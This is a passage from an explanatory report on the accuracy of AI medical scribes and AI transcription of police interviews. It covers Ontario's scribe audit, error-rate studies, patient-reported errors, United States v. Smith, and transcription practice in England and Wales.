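| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's response |
|---|---|
| 5. Give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight, and set minimum scores for them | Refused to change the weights; agreed to set minimum scores |
| 6. Adopt good practice from elsewhere, and have scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note | Agreed; will study whether mandatory confirmation is feasible in future procurements |
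| 7. Obtain independent security reports when companies bid and every year afterwards, and check their contents | Agreed; current scribe contracts now require annual reports, and the agency will assess requiring them from bidders "where feasible" |
| 8. Require evidence of bias testing, or carry out its own tests | Agreed; will require test results from vendors in future |
| 9. Require live demonstrations | Agreed; will "consider" them in future procurements |

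Supply Ontario defended the weights, arguing that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together gave enough importance to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. The first stage covered some of these, but it relied on companies' declarations about their own products. All 20 approved companies had declared that their systems produced comprehensive notes, but 17 then submitted at least one note with key details missing.

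The promised minimum scores may not fix this, because Supply Ontario said the scores would ensure an emphasis on security and privacy controls and did not mention accuracy. Its commitments on bias tests, live demonstrations and confirmation of review apply only to future procurements, so they require nothing new of the companies already on the list.

### Changes since the test

The list has grown since the audit. A copy from December 2025 named 18 companies, and a copy from July 2026 names the same 18 and 11 new ones. Supply Ontario invited new bidders in January 2026 and barred companies already on the list from applying, according to its announcement (2026). The existing companies therefore did not have to pass a second round. The deadline for new bids was January 23, according to *Artificial Intelligence Solutions* (2026), a copy of the tender notice. This was almost four months before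 Spence published the recommendations, although the auditors had finished their fieldwork in November 2025.

The agency's page for the list mentions no re-test of the original systems, and no published results show whether their current versions would do better on the same two recordings. Some have probably improved, since language models and speech recognition are much better than in 2024. France Gélinas, health critic for the opposition New Democratic Party, wants the province to restart the process and make every approved company reapply.

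According to the C.D. Howe Institute, the government has said it has acted on some of the audit's recommendations, but the institute's summary does not identify them. Spence's office follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five, so its first check is due in 2028.

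## AI scribe notes in real clinics

Ontario's two simulated consultations could not measure how often scribes make mistakes with real patients. Four other studies provide more evidence, although only one took place in working clinics. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors checked an AI scribe's draft notes about their own patients.

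The other three used simulated consultations, which let researchers run the same conversation through several products. Biro, Handley and colleagues tested two products at MedStar Health, a US hospital group, in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025). The Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US armed forces, compared 11 products with 18 clinicians. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published the results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, and the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises them. Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three products in *One note in three* (2026).

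| Study | Notes tested | Date of the systems | Who judged the notes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits, one product | July and August 2024 | The doctors who had seen the patients | Errors in 32% of notes |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 drafts from 11 scripts, two products | Mid-2024 or earlier | Junior doctors who had read the scripts aloud | Errors in 70% of notes |
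| Veterans Health Administration | Notes on five simulated visits, 11 products | Probably early 2024 | 30 raters who did not know who or what had written each note | AI notes scored lower than clinicians' notes in all five cases |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 drafts from 142 simulated consultations, three products | June and August 2026 | AI models, with two clinicians checking samples | Errors in 31% of notes |

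### Doctors checking their own notes

In the UC Davis pilot, 31 volunteer doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes. The organisers asked each doctor to check 20 drafts, but most checked fewer, for a total of 356. The doctors filled in a short questionnaire for each draft they checked, typically about four hours after the visit. They rated errors from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected the draft).

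| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where the doctor rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: the doctor would have included the information | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination: nobody discussed it | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: something from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias: wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

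Omissions were the most common error, but a larger share of the hallucinations were dangerous. Doctors rated the danger as 4 or 5 for 22% of hallucinations and 11% of omissions, though these percentages represent only nine and seven notes. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

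Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5. At that rate, about 400 of all 7,545 drafts would have contained one. This estimate is rough because the doctors did not choose the 356 drafts at random.

These were errors in drafts, and doctors may have corrected them before signing. The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Doctors had left 15% of these unchanged, and in the median note they had changed 9% of the words. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. The data don't show whether doctors left a note unedited because it was correct or because they had no time to read it.

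The other three studies also tested drafts. Few researchers have compared real drafts with the notes doctors signed, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, so nobody knows what share of the errors reaches patients' files.

### Background noise and face masks

The Veterans Health Administration's study shows how much the recording matters. Actors played the patients in five primary care visits, and clinicians and AI tools wrote notes from the audio. Raters gave each note a score out of 50 based on ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The scores below come from Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a repost of a news report.

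| Simulated visit | Difficulty in the recording | Clinicians | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Loud background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | Doctor and patient wearing masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 |
| New patient | Both speakers had accents | 41.8 | 38.7 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient had an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 |

The differences in the two cases with accents were not statistically significant, but two recordings are too few to show that scribes handle accents well. In the back pain case, the noise ruined the AI notes but hardly affected the clinicians' notes, which had the highest score of any case.

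The clinicians had some advantages over doctors in a real clinic because, as Federal Practitioner reports, they did not write their notes under normal working conditions. The AI tools were also old by the time the results appeared in April 2026. They came from a government competition that ran from January to May 2024, according to Microsoft's *DAX Copilot AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024). Newer tools might do better in noise, but the study did not test them.

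### Errors in newer systems

Fox and colleagues tested much newer systems, which still made serious errors. None of the 142 consultations involved a real patient. Fifty-seven were recordings of British doctors with actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 search every note twelve times for errors, and it flagged 5,898 suspected errors as important enough to examine. Claude and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then read the full transcript and tried to refute each one, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings, which the researchers estimate correspond to about 265 distinct errors, since different searches often found the same one. A doctor on the research team judged 20 of 21 sampled findings correct, and an outside clinician judged 12 of 12 correct.

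The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. One scribe recorded half the dose of paracetamol the doctor had prescribed. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. An emergency doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In one visit, the doctor mentioned a thumb splint and immediately changed this to a wrist brace, but two products recorded that the splint had been applied.

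Some of the findings may have little relevance to real clinics. The products had no access to a patient record and often invented a name or sex for the patient or turned "yesterday" into a specific date. In a hospital, the patient's record would supply some of this information. Excluding these two kinds of error, the share of notes with an error falls from 31% to 25%. The researchers work for Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They have published their findings and instructions so that others can repeat the test.

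### Why the rates differ

The doctors at UC Davis found errors in 32% of notes, and Fox and colleagues found them in 31%. The two groups counted errors differently, so neither result confirms the other.

The strictness of the judge makes the biggest difference to how many notes are found to contain errors. Fox and colleagues had Claude review the suspected errors in 115 notes twice, using the same transcripts but different instructions. When they told it to reject every error that it could defensibly reject, 28% of the notes had at least one error left. When they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, 97% did. GPT-5.5, with the strict instruction, found errors in 55%. The 31% is probably near the low end, because the two clinicians also reviewed 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected and considered all of them genuine.

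The studies also define errors differently. In the UC Davis pilot, an omission was anything missing from the note that the doctor would have included, while Fox and colleagues' models often rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. The UC Davis figures also exclude errors that doctors rated as zero risk. One of these was made-up advice about substance abuse, which a stricter judge would surely have counted.

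Studies also report errors as percentages of different totals. Omissions made up 69% of the errors that Biro and colleagues counted but only 23% of those in the 2026 test. However, 15% of the notes in the 2026 test had omissions, close to the 18% at UC Davis. Other studies report errors as a share of sentences. In one cited by Fox and colleagues, by researchers with ties to a vendor, 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes were hallucinated. As with Whisper's short segments, a low rate per sentence can mean a much higher rate per note.

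The measured error rate also depends on who judges the notes, because clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. In another vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The true rate could be closer to either figure.

Reviewers who can consult a recording or transcript will find errors they would miss from memory. The UC Davis doctors relied on memory, hours after the visit and often after seeing other patients, so they probably missed some omissions. The junior doctors at MedStar had just read the script aloud, which may partly explain why they found errors in 70% of notes. But a doctor who saw the patient also knows what the examination showed, including findings that nobody said aloud and that a transcript would therefore lack.

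### Why omissions are hard to notice

A missing diagnosis is harder for a doctor to spot than an invented one, because the doctor has to recall it without a prompt rather than recognise that a sentence on the screen is wrong. Biro and colleagues suggest that recall is especially difficult for doctors who review their notes after seeing several patients. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are also hard to spot because AI scribes fill gaps with plausible language, so the rest of the note still reads coherently.

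A doctor at UC Davis might have noticed the invented diabetes at a glance. Another draft left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. That omission is much easier to miss, and the doctor rated it 5.

AI reviewers also often miss omissions, even with the full transcript. Fox and colleagues report a companion study in which language models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from correct ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two versions of this method still caught only 37% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6% of correct notes.

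### Errors that patients found

An AI summary can reverse a diagnosis by leaving out one word. In August 2026, Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, publicised the case of a woman whose AI-written summary said she had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Her MRI result was "null demyelination". The woman, who works in the NHS, noticed the error herself. The hospital corrected it but, by her account, told her it was a typo.

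The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes three more cases. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A third recorded that a doctor had told the patient to keep taking Prozac, when the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned it.

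Clinicians are supposed to check each note before anyone relies on it, but Healthwatch heard from several patients who had noticed errors that their doctors had missed. Patients can be good at finding such errors, since they know their own medicines and have to read only one note. But they can only correct notes that they see and understand. The woman with the MRI result knew enough medicine to question it. Another patient might have believed the diagnosis, and other doctors might have copied it into later notes.

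Some patients may also have more trouble getting an error corrected. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the AI notes did not match what they had meant to say, and that their GPs were unaware of their communication needs or unwilling to accommodate them.

These cases don't show how often errors occur. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) drew on 44 stories from people who chose to come forward, and patients who never noticed an error had little reason to do so. One person had a good experience, with a clinic letter that was more accurate than some earlier ones.

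Healthwatch also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of their clinicians probably weren't using one, but patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check its notes. In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if clinicians committed to checking the notes.

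Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 were using an AI scribe. Of these users, 32% said that errors occurred often or always. They reported the most problems in consultations with several people, with complicated medical histories or in languages other than English. Even so, 55% of them rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones.

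### What scribes leave out of patients' accounts

An AI scribe's note can be factually accurate and still leave out much of what the patient was trying to say. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh reviewed 27 articles about AI scribes and found that summaries tend to favour clinical information over patients' stories and experience of illness. The tools can also miss facial expressions, gestures and emotional state, according to the university's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* (2026).

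Rebecca Andrews, a doctor at UConn Health in Connecticut, said in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that a patient's hesitation can tell a doctor a lot, but a scribe that works from speech will leave it out. She also described a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe wrongly inferred that the patient was vegetarian.

Better speech recognition would not prevent some of these omissions, because the information was never in the audio. Cameras might capture some of it. In a simulated test of medication histories that Fox and colleagues cite, a scribe with video made almost none of the omissions that occurred with audio alone. But a camera would make the consultation less private, and the Edinburgh researchers found that patients may already hold back information about drug use, domestic abuse or mental health when they know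 that an AI is listening. In the Healthwatch poll, 48% of people were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% when discussing domestic abuse.

Scribes may also affect what doctors remember. Writing a note by hand gives the doctor time to think about what the patient said. Some clinicians in the Edinburgh review reported not recognising their own notes, or not remembering the patient at the next visit. If this is common, it weakens the main safeguard against omissions, which depends on the doctor's memory.

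### Time, burnout and attention

The largest study of how much time scribes save, published in *JAMA* in 2026, followed 8,581 clinicians at five US health systems, including 1,809 who adopted a scribe. The adopters used products from Ambience, Nuance and Abridge, according to *The AI Scribe Reality Check* (Pennic, 2026). The researchers compared changes in the adopters' working time with changes among colleagues who had not adopted a scribe.

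Clinicians who adopted AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, a reduction of about 10%. They also saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. Time spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026). TechTarget reported that clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved about 27 minutes.

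These savings come to between 80 minutes and a little over two hours in a week with 40 hours of appointments, well below the five to seven hours that Ontario's procurement minister cited. At four of the five health systems, clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so the adopters may have been those who expected to benefit.

The benefit to doctors' well-being seems larger than the time savings would suggest. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Both scribes improved scores on a questionnaire about stress and burnout, by 2.8 and 2.7 points, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. The random assignment makes this better evidence than most on the subject, but the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers. Xi (2026) reports in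 *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that the scribes still made clinically significant mistakes.

Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the *JAMA* study, told RheumNow that the minutes saved probably don't fully explain the reduction in burnout. Listening to a patient may also be less tiring without typing at the same time. Doctors often report feeling more present with patients (Leung, 2025, *AI Scribes in Health Care*), but few studies have asked patients whether they notice a difference.

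### How accurate are doctors' own notes?

Doctors made mistakes in records long before AI scribes. In March 2025, Healthwatch England surveyed 1,800 adults, and 23% had noticed errors or missing details in their medical records. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* gives a breakdown for this group:

- 29% said that a diagnosed condition was missing.
- 16% found wrong information about their medication.
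- 9% found a condition that they did not have.
- 13% had missed important tests or treatment because of wrong information.

Most of these errors probably had nothing to do with AI, since only 14% of GPs in the August 2025 survey were using a scribe. Healthwatch blamed inaccurate note-taking by staff and poor links between health services. We cannot compare the 23% with the error rates for AI notes because it is a share of people, not notes, covers records that may go back decades, and leaves out errors that people never noticed.

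A fair comparison needs human and AI notes on the same or similar visits, and the few studies that provide one have had mixed results. Clinicians did better in the Veterans Health Administration's study. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the AI scribe scored 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians scored 34.6, but the study compared only 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, while the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe matched human scribes on adult patients but did worse on children.

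All of these studies scored the overall quality of notes, which is different from counting errors, because a well-organised note with a wrong dose can still get a good score. Raters may also disagree widely. In a 2017 study of emergency notes, cited by Fox and colleagues, two ratings of the same note on a common quality scale were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. Several of the researchers had ties to Suki, the company that makes the scribe, which makes the unfavourable result more credible. Some of the "hallucinations" in doctors' notes may have been things the doctor observed but did not say aloud. On this evidence, AI drafts are probably somewhat less accurate than notes doctors write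 with enough time. It is less clear how they compare with notes doctors write at the end of a long day.

### Harm to patients

No study appears to measure how often errors in scribe notes harm patients. In 2025, Leung pointed out that nobody was systematically collecting such data, and the main studies published since have not provided them. The severity ratings at UC Davis were doctors' estimates of what could happen if an error stayed in the note. The *JAMA* study of time savings did not assess the quality of the notes or the patients' health. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare signed notes with recordings and then follow the patients to see whether the errors affected their treatment.

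*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) examined 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in two Massachusetts hospital systems between February 2023 and February 2025. Notes written with AI scribes described more psychiatric symptoms than the others. But in visits with AI scribes, the odds that the doctor made a referral, recorded a new diagnosis or prescribed an antidepressant were 17% lower than in visits without a scribe during the same period. The odds in visits with human scribes were not significantly different.

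One worrying explanation is that doctors pay less attention to symptoms when software writes them down. The scribes may instead have recorded passing remarks about stress or poor sleep that needed no treatment, and doctors who use scribes may differ from those who don't. The researchers did not track whether the patients' health got better or worse.

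## AI transcripts of police interviews

In June 2026, a federal judge in Michigan had to decide whether a suspect had asked the police for a lawyer. An AI transcript of the interview quoted him as saying, "But I need to have an attorney here." In the recording, he asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

The case was *United States v. Smith*, and eDiscovery Today quotes the main passages of the ruling. Two detectives from Taylor, Michigan, interviewed Smith on August 1, 2025, the day after his arrest. Before US police question anyone in custody, they must explain the person's Miranda rights, which include the rights to remain silent and to have a lawyer. The detectives gave Smith a printed list of these rights and had him initial each one. He later asked the court to exclude the interview from evidence.

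The police must stop questioning a suspect who asks for a lawyer, but only if the request is unambiguous. "I need to have an attorney here" would probably have been clear enough. A suspect who asks whether he needs a lawyer has not requested one, so the detectives could continue. Judge Terrence Berg ruled that Smith had never clearly asked for a lawyer and refused to exclude the interview.

The software replaced one of the eight words with a different word, so the sentence has a word error rate of 1/8, or 12.5%. If that were the only error in a 5,000-word interview, the rate for the whole interview would be 0.02%.

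The government had supplied the transcript to help the court and the defence follow the audio, and no court reporter had checked it. Berg found the error by listening to the recording. If the police had kept only the transcript, he would have had to weigh it against what Smith and the detectives remembered more than ten months later.

This error favoured Smith, because a judge who trusted the transcript might have excluded the interview. Software could also make the opposite error and turn a clear request for a lawyer into a question, and the defence would then have to find the mistake.

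### How an interview reaches a jury in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the jury often doesn't hear the recording of a suspect's interview. Three linguists described the police transcription process at the House of Lords Public Services Committee's first hearing on the subject, on September 3, 2025 (Public Services Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025).

The police record the interview. If the case is going to court, a civilian typist who works for the force usually turns the recording into a "record of taped interview", which may be a full transcript, a summary or a mixture. The typist or an officer signs a statement that it is accurate. The record goes to the prosecutors and then to the defence, and the two sides agree which parts the jury will hear. At the trial, a police officer who may not have been at the interview usually reads those parts aloud with a prosecution barrister,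 one as the suspect and the other as the interviewer.

The codes of practice for police interviews do not require a transcript. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, told the committee that the practice of reading transcripts aloud in court may have started because cassettes were hard to play in old courtrooms. She had found no good reason for it to continue.

Police officers gave the committee some practical reasons in a later session of *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), on September 17. Mark Kenny, a superintendent in Greater Manchester, said an interview can last for hours when the lawyers need only 20 or 30 minutes of it. Some recordings are hard to understand, and suspects under stress may come across worse on video than on paper. Richard Kempshall, a detective inspector in London's Metropolitan Police, had cut a four-hour interview down to about ten minutes of clips, alongside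 a full transcript.

Jurors may also judge a suspect differently depending on whether they hear the interview or read it. In *For the Record*, Deamer and colleagues tested how converting speech to text affects the evidence. Haworth, who worked on the same project, told the Public Services Committee that one group had listened to an interview while another read the transcript. The two groups, about 250 people in all, differed significantly in whether they thought the suspect was telling the truth. James Tompkinson, another linguist on the project, added that the direction of the effect can depend on the suspect. Even a word-perfect transcript is therefore not a neutral substitute for the recording.

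### Errors in human transcripts

Police transcripts had serious problems before forces began to try AI. For example, typists with no legal training may have to decide which parts of an interview to summarise. The typists Haworth met were dedicated and had learned about ideas such as duress and consent by listening to interviews, but nobody had taught them which details matter as evidence.

A poor summary of a police interview can count against a defendant. Courts in England and Wales may draw a negative conclusion if defendants rely at trial on something they failed to mention when questioned. If a typist leaves an innocent explanation out of the summary, the defendant can appear to have invented it later.

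Punctuation varies too. In one force, a typist stopped using question marks after an officer told her not to, and everyone who later joined her group also left them out. Other typists in the same force put a question mark after everything the interviewer said. In *Smith*, the difference between a question and a statement decided the issue.

Expectations can also influence what people hear. Richard Rhodes, a forensic speech analyst, once transcribed a recording in which the police thought the speakers were discussing quantities of drugs, but the speakers were talking about how much they could lift at the gym. The example comes from Harrington's written evidence in *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*. The recording was evidential audio, which is often much less clear than a recording of a suspect's interview.

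Checks do not always catch these errors, and sometimes nobody checks the transcript. Haworth found a force in which typists signed the statement of accuracy but then sent each transcript to an officer with a note asking the officer to check it. The officers thought that the typists were now responsible and that officers could not change the document, so possibly nobody was checking. The defence can ask for the recording, but may have no time to listen. As a barrister, Haworth once received a case 30 minutes before the trial, while 15 minutes' walk from the court, and the interview was 45 minutes long.

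It is unclear how often such errors lead to a wrongful conviction. Helen Fraser, who studies forensic transcription at the University of Melbourne, told the committee that researchers cannot count the cases from the records courts keep. But police produce many transcripts. One force with 14 full-time typists reported producing 80 to 90 a week, or roughly 4,000 a year, and England and Wales have 43 territorial forces.

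### No common standard

Those 43 forces have no national standard for transcribing interviews. Officers from two of the largest described different practices to the Public Services Committee in September 2025.

| | Metropolitan Police | Greater Manchester Police |
|---|---|---|
| What typists write down | Everything, word for word | Mostly word for word, with some parts summarised |
| Training | A two-day course, then regular feedback sessions | An internal manual; the force last recruited typists more than ten years ago |
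| AI transcripts for use at trial | Small, informal trials in specialist crime only | None, because of a high error rate, partly due to regional accents |

Both forces expect a shortage of typists as experienced staff retire. In London, typing up 30 minutes of audio can take a whole day, and security checks can delay a new recruit's start by up to a year.

Kempshall said that AI had saved a lot of time in the London trials but made more errors than the typists. In one case it added a third person to the conversation. He did not give error rates or name the software, so the comparison rests on an officer's impression.

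The Metropolitan Police does not let officers use AI transcripts at trial outside these tests, but officers can consult them when summarising an interview for the prosecutors who decide whether to charge the suspect. An AI error could affect that decision before a typist has heard the recording. If prosecutors decide not to charge, or the suspect pleads guilty, a court may never examine the wording.

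The linguists asked the committee to recommend playing the audio in court with a reliable transcript. They also asked it to recommend a common approach to layout, summaries and checking. The Public Services Committee (2025) wrote to the policing minister, Sarah Jones, about police transcription on December 2, 2025. The government replied in February with *Letter from Sarah Jones MP To Baroness Morris* (2026).

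The government is also setting up a national centre called Police AI, as part of a £115 million investment over three years. It will have a central role in setting national standards for AI, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). In October, Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported that forces had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements. In November, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into police technology and noted that forces were using AI for note-taking and transcription.

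### The York experiments

Lauren Harrington, a linguist at the University of York, has tested whether AI could do the typists' work. She also led the CrisperWhisper study of speakers from Bradford and Leicester.

Harrington's first large experiment, reported in *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (2023), tested commercial systems from Amazon, Google and Rev on recordings of Standard Southern British English and West Yorkshire English. Each system transcribed the recordings both in studio quality and with added "speech-shaped noise", a steady noise with a similar mix of frequencies to speech. Amazon's system had the lowest average word error rate and Google's the highest.

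Noise made the transcripts significantly worse. *Automatic transcripts*, a plain-language summary from York in the English Language Toolkit, reports that the systems also made more errors, and more problematic ones, for speakers with non-standard accents. These systems date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are probably more accurate overall. But Metzger and colleagues still found gaps between accents in newer systems, so their errors may also affect suspects unequally.

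People have similar difficulties. Harrington (2024), in *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*, also had people transcribe speech at three levels of background noise. The speech had about four times the power of the noise at the lowest level, equal power at the middle level and half the power at the highest. Across the human and AI experiments, transcripts were significantly worse with more noise and substantially worse for unfamiliar accents. A Yorkshire suspect could therefore get a poor transcript from a typist unfamiliar with the accent, as well as from software.

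Besides word error rate, Harrington looked at the substituted words and judged whether each could change the meaning. Her evidence to the Lords includes examples from several of her studies:

| What the speaker said | AI transcript | Would a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Just post the keys through, but yeah. | Just post for keys for per yeah. | Yes, the sentence makes no sense |
| it's a bit cut and chop with staff | it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff | Yes |
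| muddy | moody | Perhaps, depending on the context |
| dragon curry | drug coverage | Perhaps not, in a drugs case |
| He does a cooki- he does cooking now. | He does a cookie. He is cooking now. | Probably not |

In the last example, the speaker broke off in the middle of "cooking" and the software completed the fragment as a different word, so the transcript records something the speaker didn't say. Suspects may often stop and correct themselves under questioning, so this kind of error could be common in police interviews.

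The phrase "dragon curry" came from a test on a phone recording made in a noisy pub. In another test, on a video of a band rehearsal, the systems transcribed the instruments as words and missed most of the actual speech. Harrington concluded that AI should not currently be used to transcribe poor-quality evidential audio. AI may be useful for police interviews, which usually take place in a quieter room with fixed microphones.

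Even in good recordings, a system that works well for one suspect may fail for another. OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 30% for one speaker who mumbled. Speaking rate also affected accuracy. When two people spoke at once, the software sometimes left out words that Harrington could easily hear, along with parts of the sentences before and after. This matters in an interview where a suspect, a solicitor, two officers and perhaps an interpreter may talk over each other.

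These experiments did not use real police interviews. The recordings in Harrington, Wormald and Buckley's *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* came from interviews for research on Punjabi English in Bradford, and people probably speak differently to a friendly researcher than to a detective who suspects them of a crime. The paper notes that few researchers have tested AI in police settings.

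### Why people miss errors when they check

The York researchers found that about a third of the errors in AI transcripts may change the meaning. A police force might accept such errors if its staff could reliably find and correct them. Harrington and her colleagues tested whether people could do this by giving them an AI transcript to correct.

The participants left many errors in place, including some that changed the meaning. In one recording, the software transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know", which turned a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of the participants corrected it. They knew that the transcript might contain errors and that their task was to find them. A busy officer who assumes that the transcript is mostly right might do worse, though an officer who was at the interview might remember what the suspect meant.

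This happens partly because of priming, which makes people tend to hear what they expect to hear, such as a word they have just read. "Yeah I know" also sounds enough like "yeah, no" that the recording may seem to confirm the mistake. Experts in forensic transcription try to avoid priming by starting with no information about the case.

Adding reviewers catches fewer errors than it would if they checked independently. A police transcript may pass from the interviewing officer to a disclosure officer, a prosecutor and a trial barrister. If each listened to the recording and had an independent 40% chance of catching an error, the chance that all four would miss it would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. But they all see the same text, so the second reviewer is more likely to miss an error that the first missed. Some will read the transcript without listening to the recording. Kempshall told the Public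 Services Committee that errors are often "compounded on review", and that he had found many in a trial the week before.

Priming can also affect judges and jurors. Judge Berg heard "Do" even though the transcript in front of him had "But", which shows that priming does not always determine what a listener hears. However, he had a reason to listen closely because that sentence was in legal dispute. A wrong word that nobody has challenged will rarely get the same attention.

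### Combining AI and human transcription

In her evidence to the Lords, Harrington accepts that police forces could use AI to produce a first draft of an interview transcript when the recording is good enough, as long as people check the draft in a carefully designed process.

Part of the case for such a combination is that the present system has weaknesses. An AI draft could cover the whole interview, so a typist would not have to decide what to summarise. Typists could also spend less time on routine typing and more on difficult passages. Because a shortage of typists is approaching, a force that rejects AI might get more summaries and longer delays instead of better transcripts.

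Harrington's conditions go well beyond asking an officer to read through the draft:

- The force first decides whether the recording is suitable, considering its sound quality, the speakers and how often they interrupt each other.
- Trained transcribers who know the accent correct the draft, with good headphones and enough time.
- Someone independent of the case checks the result, without seeing information or suggested wordings that could influence what they hear.
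- Researchers test the whole process, including the human corrections, before courts rely on it.

The second and third conditions conflict somewhat. Anyone who corrects an AI draft has already seen a suggested wording, so correction alone can't provide an independent check. A second person could transcribe the most important passages from the audio without seeing the draft, and then compare the two versions. Forensic laboratories sometimes use a similar method, in which two experts produce separate transcripts and then compare them.

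Independently transcribing every interview would cancel out much of the time saved, but juries usually hear only extracts. At the London typists' rate of a day for 30 minutes of audio, ten minutes of evidence would take about a third of a day. The defence would need a say in which passages to check, because the prosecution's selection may leave out a remark that helps the suspect.

The other linguists who spoke to the Public Services Committee were more sceptical. Fraser uses AI transcripts every day for convenience but would not recommend them as police evidence in the foreseeable future. Tompkinson thought that good headphones and playback software for typists would be a better first investment. He also worried about who would be accountable for an AI transcript in court, since software, unlike a typist, cannot explain why it wrote a particular word.

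AI transcripts may also spread before any force has designed such a process. Some systems that store police evidence can already produce one with one click, and several forces have told researchers they are exploring AI for body-camera video and emergency calls. Harrington warns that an officer who reads such a transcript early in an investigation may be primed by its errors from then on, even if a typist later makes a better one for the trial.

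## AI-drafted witness statements and police reports

A verbatim interview transcript keeps the speaker's words in their original order. To draft a witness statement or police report, a language model selects parts of the conversation, rearranges them and rewords them as a first-person account. The witness or officer then signs the result as their own.

Word error rate is no use for judging an AI-drafted statement or report, because every sentence can differ from the recording without being wrong. A reviewer has to decide whether the meaning has changed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, gives the example of a person who says "yeah" while an officer is talking, to show that they are listening. A transcript would still say "yeah", but a drafted report might state that the person agreed, or even confessed.

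Police officers have always selected and reworded what witnesses say too, since they usually write statements on a witness's behalf. The fair comparison for an AI draft is therefore an officer's version, which may also be wrong.

### The Hertfordshire trial

Hertfordshire Constabulary, a police force north of London, tried a tool called ADA on video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. After each interview, ADA transcribes the audio and takes two or three minutes to draft a statement on the MG11, the standard form for witness statements. The officer corrects the draft, and the witness reads and signs it. The statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, including any swearing.

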